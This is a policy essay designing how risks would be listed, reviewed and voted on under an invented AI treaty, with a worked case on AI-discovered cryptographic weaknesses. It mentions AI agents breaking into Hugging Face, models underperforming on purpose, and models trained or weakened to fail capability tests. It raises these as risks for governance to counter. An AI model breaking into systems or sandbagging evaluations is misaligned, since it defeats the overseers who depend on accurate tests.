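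A government that wants to keep a risk out of Part A could also accept it in Part B and then resist every attempt to move it up. Each Part B entry should therefore have a deadline, perhaps two years after listing, for the panel to publish a finding on whether it now belongs in Part A.

### Who may propose an entry

If only governments can propose changes to the list, some hazards will stay off it until a government takes them up. After the Salisbury attack, seven months passed before any government proposed adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The drug conventions let the World Health Organization propose changes as well as governments.

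The invented treaty should follow the drug conventions and let the panel propose entries if two thirds of its experts agree. Any member state could also propose one. Requiring a third of the members to support a proposal first, as the second MIRI version does for amendments, would mean finding 14 governments in a treaty with 40 members. That threshold is reasonable for amending the treaty's text but far too high for adding an entry to a list.

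Experts on the panel may propose the risks they study and then approve their own proposals. Limiting the panel to three proposals a year, except in emergencies, would force them to choose the most important risks. Experts who wrote a proposal should also not take part in assessing it. Companies, researchers and whistleblowers could petition the panel, which would have to reply in writing.

### Who assesses it

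Governments already have a scientific body for AI, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add briefs on particular subjects. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

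The Secretary-General recommended the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them for a term that began on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with two abstentions. According to the UN account of the meeting, the United States voted against and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate. Ukraine abstained over a possible conflict of interest, saying that the expert Russia had nominated managed a large state-owned bank.

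The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months into the term. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, and warns that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. On 21 September the panel published its first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that stopping the incident is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. The brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later, and a listing body has to make the same distinction.

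The mandate would probably allow the panel to do part of the listing work. Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026), a report on the panel's first months, notes that the panel may not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The panel could arguably find that multi-agent risk meets three of the four draft criteria without breaching those limits, because governments would have written the criteria and would still make the decision. It could not recommend putting the risk in Part A.

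Other limits are harder to work around. The panel summarises existing research and cannot demand documents from companies. It also cannot cover military subjects, which would exclude much of the evidence on weapons and on hacking by states. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that opens in September 2027, and the United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, opposes the panel.

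A listing decision could seldom wait for the UN AI panel's annual report, so it would usually rest on the panel's briefs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The UN's climate panel checks its work much more thoroughly, but each of its assessments takes six to seven years.

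The International AI Safety Report is separate from the UN panel, although the UN has a representative on its advisory panel. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Britain announced the project at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* give the chair the final say on who writes the report. This helps produce a coherent survey on time, but it gives one person too much influence over a finding that would impose duties on companies. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it looks.

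The treaty needs its own committee to do the listing work, rather than leaving it to either body. The committee, perhaps 25 experts, would judge one proposal at a time and vote on each criterion. It could use both reports as evidence, and a warning in either could prompt a proposal. The main drawback is duplicated work, but there would be little of it because the committee would not survey the whole field.

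### When companies hold the evidence

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosing one doesn't remove a member from the panel. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. A shared donor is a weaker conflict than a salary, and the panel's brief on OpenAI's agents was critical. Still, outsiders can't easily tell how the panel handles such ties. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves open how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

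Companies have the best evidence about their models, and a panel that cannot question them would learn of many dangers late. This is the drawback of excluding everyone with industry ties, as the EU does for its scientific panel. The Stockholm committee, for example, heard about uses of chemicals only after finishing its evaluations. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise before governments settled the UN panel's design. The experts responsible for the main report would have no direct industry ties, each working group could include up to three people who did, and companies would have a separate advisory council.

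In decisions about what to list, company staff should act as witnesses who could submit data and answer questions but not vote. The panel would also need a way to get evidence that nobody volunteers. Under a European Commission (2025) regulation, the EU's panel can ask the Commission to request information from a model's provider. An international panel could make such requests through the member state where the company is based.

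A government may withhold test results to protect its own companies, so the treaty should say what happens if it refuses to share them. The panel could assume that the missing results are as bad as is plausible, much as OpenAI does when it suspects a model of underperforming on purpose. This assumption would sometimes be unfair, but a company could end it by providing the results.

Governments should see the panel's finding before publication but not edit it. Morse and colleagues would let two thirds of a council of governments change the wording of the UN panel's report, and let single governments add dissenting footnotes. The footnotes are a good idea, but letting governments rewrite the report would blur the difference between what the evidence supports and what governments want. Under CITES, keeping the two separate lets outsiders notice when a vote goes against the advice.

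### The vote, and whom it binds

Consensus would give every government a veto, and members of the Rotterdam Convention have used theirs to keep chrysotile asbestos off its list since 2006. A simple two-thirds vote, as in CITES, would let countries without AI companies outvote the few that have them. The Montreal Protocol's double majority is the best model, partly because its members have never had to use it. The invented treaty could require two thirds of the votes, including more than half of the "host states", the countries where leading developers are based. If all 40 members voted and five were host states, a proposal would need 27 votes, including at least three from host states.

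If only the United States and China qualify as host states, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. Drafters who want to avoid this should define a host state broadly, for example as any country with at least one developer whose models cross a compute threshold, so that five or six countries qualify.

Changes that strengthen an existing entry should bind every state in the treaty, as adjustments under the Montreal Protocol do. States would be reluctant to accept that for new harms, so they should have 60 days to opt out of a new entry. The treaty should forbid blanket declarations like those that exempt Australia, India and China from every addition to the Stockholm Convention's lists that they have not ratified.

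An entry could still fail if a developer's host state opts out of it. CITES reduces this problem because its trade rules bind importers as well as exporters. Members of the AI treaty could likewise require any model offered in their markets to meet the duties, wherever its developer is based. This works only if developers need those markets more than the members need the models. If only a few small countries tried it, they would mostly lose access to the models.

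### Emergency entries and exemptions

Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. That is enough time for two governments that already agree, but too short for a panel to examine evidence, and either government could end the measure by doing nothing.

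The WHO can declare an emergency quickly because one official decides, but the Ebola declaration came late when officials feared offending the affected countries. A small group is harder to pressure than one official. Seven members of the AI panel could serve as a standing group that can add an emergency entry to the list with five votes. The entry would bind every member country at once, with no opt-out, and should require only testing, security and reporting.

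Drafters can work out how long the entry should last by adding up the steps that follow it. If the panel has 60 days to review the evidence, governments have 60 days to object, a vote takes 30 days and the opt-out period is 60 days, the entry should last 210 days. It should then lapse, and the standing group should not be able to renew it on the same evidence. Otherwise it could become permanent, as the temporary American order on fentanyl-related substances did.

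Some work on a listed harm has to continue, because defenders need to study attacks. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, subject to a veto by any council member. The Stockholm Convention's exemptions are a better model because countries must register them and most expire. Allowing no exemptions can be worse than allowing them, as the opt-outs over UV-328 in aircraft showed.

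The AI treaty should close applications for exemptions 30 days after the panel starts its review, to avoid the flood of late requests that Stockholm had. The panel would consider any late applications and could grant exemptions for at most one year. Each exemption should name a project, because AI companies can describe nearly everything they do as research, and a general research exemption would free them from the entry altogether.

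### Review dates and expiry

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight earlier agreements end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

Finke then grades seven possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI on how accurately each tracks the danger, how easily governments could verify it, how much freedom it leaves them and whether it has worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents but tracks the danger badly, while a condition based on progress in safety research tracks it well but is harder to verify. Finke therefore recommends combining them. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions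 for relaxing it. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

With an expiry date like that, developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the time preparing to race, and lobbyists know when to press their case. An expiry date on a single list entry does less harm because the rest of the treaty continues. The invented treaty could have the panel review every entry every two years without waiting for a sponsor, which would avoid the decades-long wait that coca leaf had. Two years is also shorter than the three-year interval between conferences in the MIRI draft.

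After the review, a Part A entry that no longer met the criteria could drop to Part B by default, unless a majority voted to keep it in Part A. That way, governments wouldn't have to vote to loosen a rule, which they find hard to do. But entries where a mistake would be irreversible, such as help with biological weapons, should move only by a vote. Exemptions and emergency entries should expire automatically.

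States also need a way to leave the whole treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice, reasoning that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long and that members must be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Four months would make joining easier, but a state could then leave after an emergency entry is added but before the permanent entry that follows it. A notice period of six to nine months would close most of that gap.

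### A worked case: weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) named no algorithms. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. After a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

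Suppose the invented treaty had been in force that day. Its members would first need to know whether Annex 1 already covered the problem. It probably would, because using such a weakness to read private data or forge a digital signature would be a cyberattack, and Part A already lists "help with cyberattacks". Breaking cryptography would be a new capability leading to a listed harm, so the panel could add it to its guidance on thresholds without a vote.

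But drafters might have defined a cyberattack as breaking into a computer. Decrypting messages copied from a cable would not fit that definition, so the members would need a new entry. The table shows both possibilities, using the deadlines above.

| Date | Day | If the existing entry covers it | If it needs a new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | 0 | Developers report the discovery | Developers report the discovery |
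| 12 December | 7 | Panel confirms that the entry applies | Standing group makes an emergency entry |
| 26 December | 21 | Panel adds a threshold for breaking cryptography in use | |
| 11 January 2027 | 37 | | Requests for exemptions close |
| 25 January | 51 | Developers must have tested their models against the threshold | |
| 10 February | 67 | | Panel publishes its finding |
| 11 April | 127 | | Entry adopted if too few governments object |
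| 11 May | 157 | | Vote, if enough governments objected |
| 10 June | 187 | | Entry binds every member that has not opted out (10 July after a vote) |

The emergency entry would require every developer to secure any such method, test whether its own models could find one, and report the results confidentially. This would be the most valuable step because, if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could soon do the same and might make its findings public.

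The panel's review would be difficult because the evidence is secret and would be dangerous to publish. A few panel members could examine the methods under strict confidentiality and publish only whether each criterion was met. The US government might refuse to show the methods to an expert from China, and other members would then have to rely on what American and British officials told them. The companies' announcement would be useful evidence because they risk regulation by making it, although it also advertises what their models can do.

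The entry would easily meet the draft criterion on scale because so much finance depends on encryption. It would probably meet the speed criterion too, as even Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves until the first half of 2027 to switch their own systems. It would be weakest on the route criterion, because nobody has publicly shown how far the weaknesses go towards a working attack. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the weaknesses do not break a standard widely used in online finance. A cautious panel might choose Part B and keep the stricter duties only until the emergency entry lapsed.

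Developers release new models faster than this procedure can finish. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI published its conclusion that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, and it released a successor about 75 days later, in mid-November. The emergency entry would arrive within a tenth of that time and the new threshold within a third. The permanent entry would take two and a half times as long as the gap between the two events, or nearly three times as long if governments voted.

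The models would also have changed by then. The UN panel's July report, as described in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), puts the doubling time for the complexity of tasks AI can do at four to seven months. At that rate, complexity would grow by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.9 over 187 days, and by a factor of at least 128 over the four years and one month that Stockholm's members took to list medium-chain paraffins. A six-month procedure is tolerable if the entry names a harm, because the harm will still be there, but it would be too slow for an entry that names a model or a test score.

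### Consent and vetoes

The emergency entry would bind a government that had never agreed to it, so Spain's old complaint that states must know what obligations they are assuming has some force here. But a state would know the criteria, the kinds of duty and the 210-day limit when it ratified, and it could opt out of the permanent entry. Although 60 days is a short time for a parliament to decide on opting out, governments could consult theirs as soon as the emergency entry appeared, which would give them almost six months in all. Countries whose constitutions require a parliamentary vote on each new duty might still be unable to join on these terms.

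Major powers will probably want more than a share of a double majority. Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to have a hard veto, and the MIRI draft assumes that the United States and China would each insist on one. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this, because neither country could weaken the limits alone. That is true of a treaty that starts with strict limits, but on a list that starts with three entries, either country could use its veto to keep other risks off.

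If vetoes are unavoidable, they are best limited to permanent entries. The two powers could let the standing group make temporary entries and the panel update thresholds, while each kept the right to block a lasting new duty. The list would then go out of date more often, but emergencies would still bring a few months of testing and reporting. It is doubtful that Washington would accept even that from an international panel, given its vote on the UN's panel.

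### Gaming and false precision

Finke warns that companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the wording of a criterion, regardless of its purpose. A developer could train a model to fail the tests for a listed capability, or submit a deliberately weakened version for testing. Others may want a restriction to stay, and Finke notes that they could deliberately cause incidents to prevent its removal. Years without incidents are also weak evidence of safety if the restrictions were preventing incidents.

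Publishing the criteria but keeping some tests secret would make gaming harder, as would changing the tests every year. Scher and colleagues propose that their technical body test models itself, which is better than relying on developers' results. The panel would still need to use judgement, and should be able to reject a clean result it does not trust, provided it gives reasons and publishes any dissent.

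That freedom leads to the complaint that a formal procedure makes guesses look like measurements. A finding that a harm could plausibly exceed $1 billion may rest on one model of a crash that has never happened. The numbers in the draft AI criteria rest on far less evidence than the measured half-lives used by the Stockholm Convention's committee, which still argues about whether those half-lives prove anything.

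The panel can at least show how uncertain it is. For each criterion, it could publish a range, the main assumption behind it, and the new evidence that would change its mind. If it put the chance that AI agents could set off a billion-dollar crash within five years at between 2% and 20%, governments would see that the experts disagree by a factor of ten. Some would use the low figure to justify voting no, which would be harder with a single agreed number. But if the panel hid the disagreement, it would lose its authority the first time an entry turned out to be wrong, and governments would then be less willing to act on its next warning.
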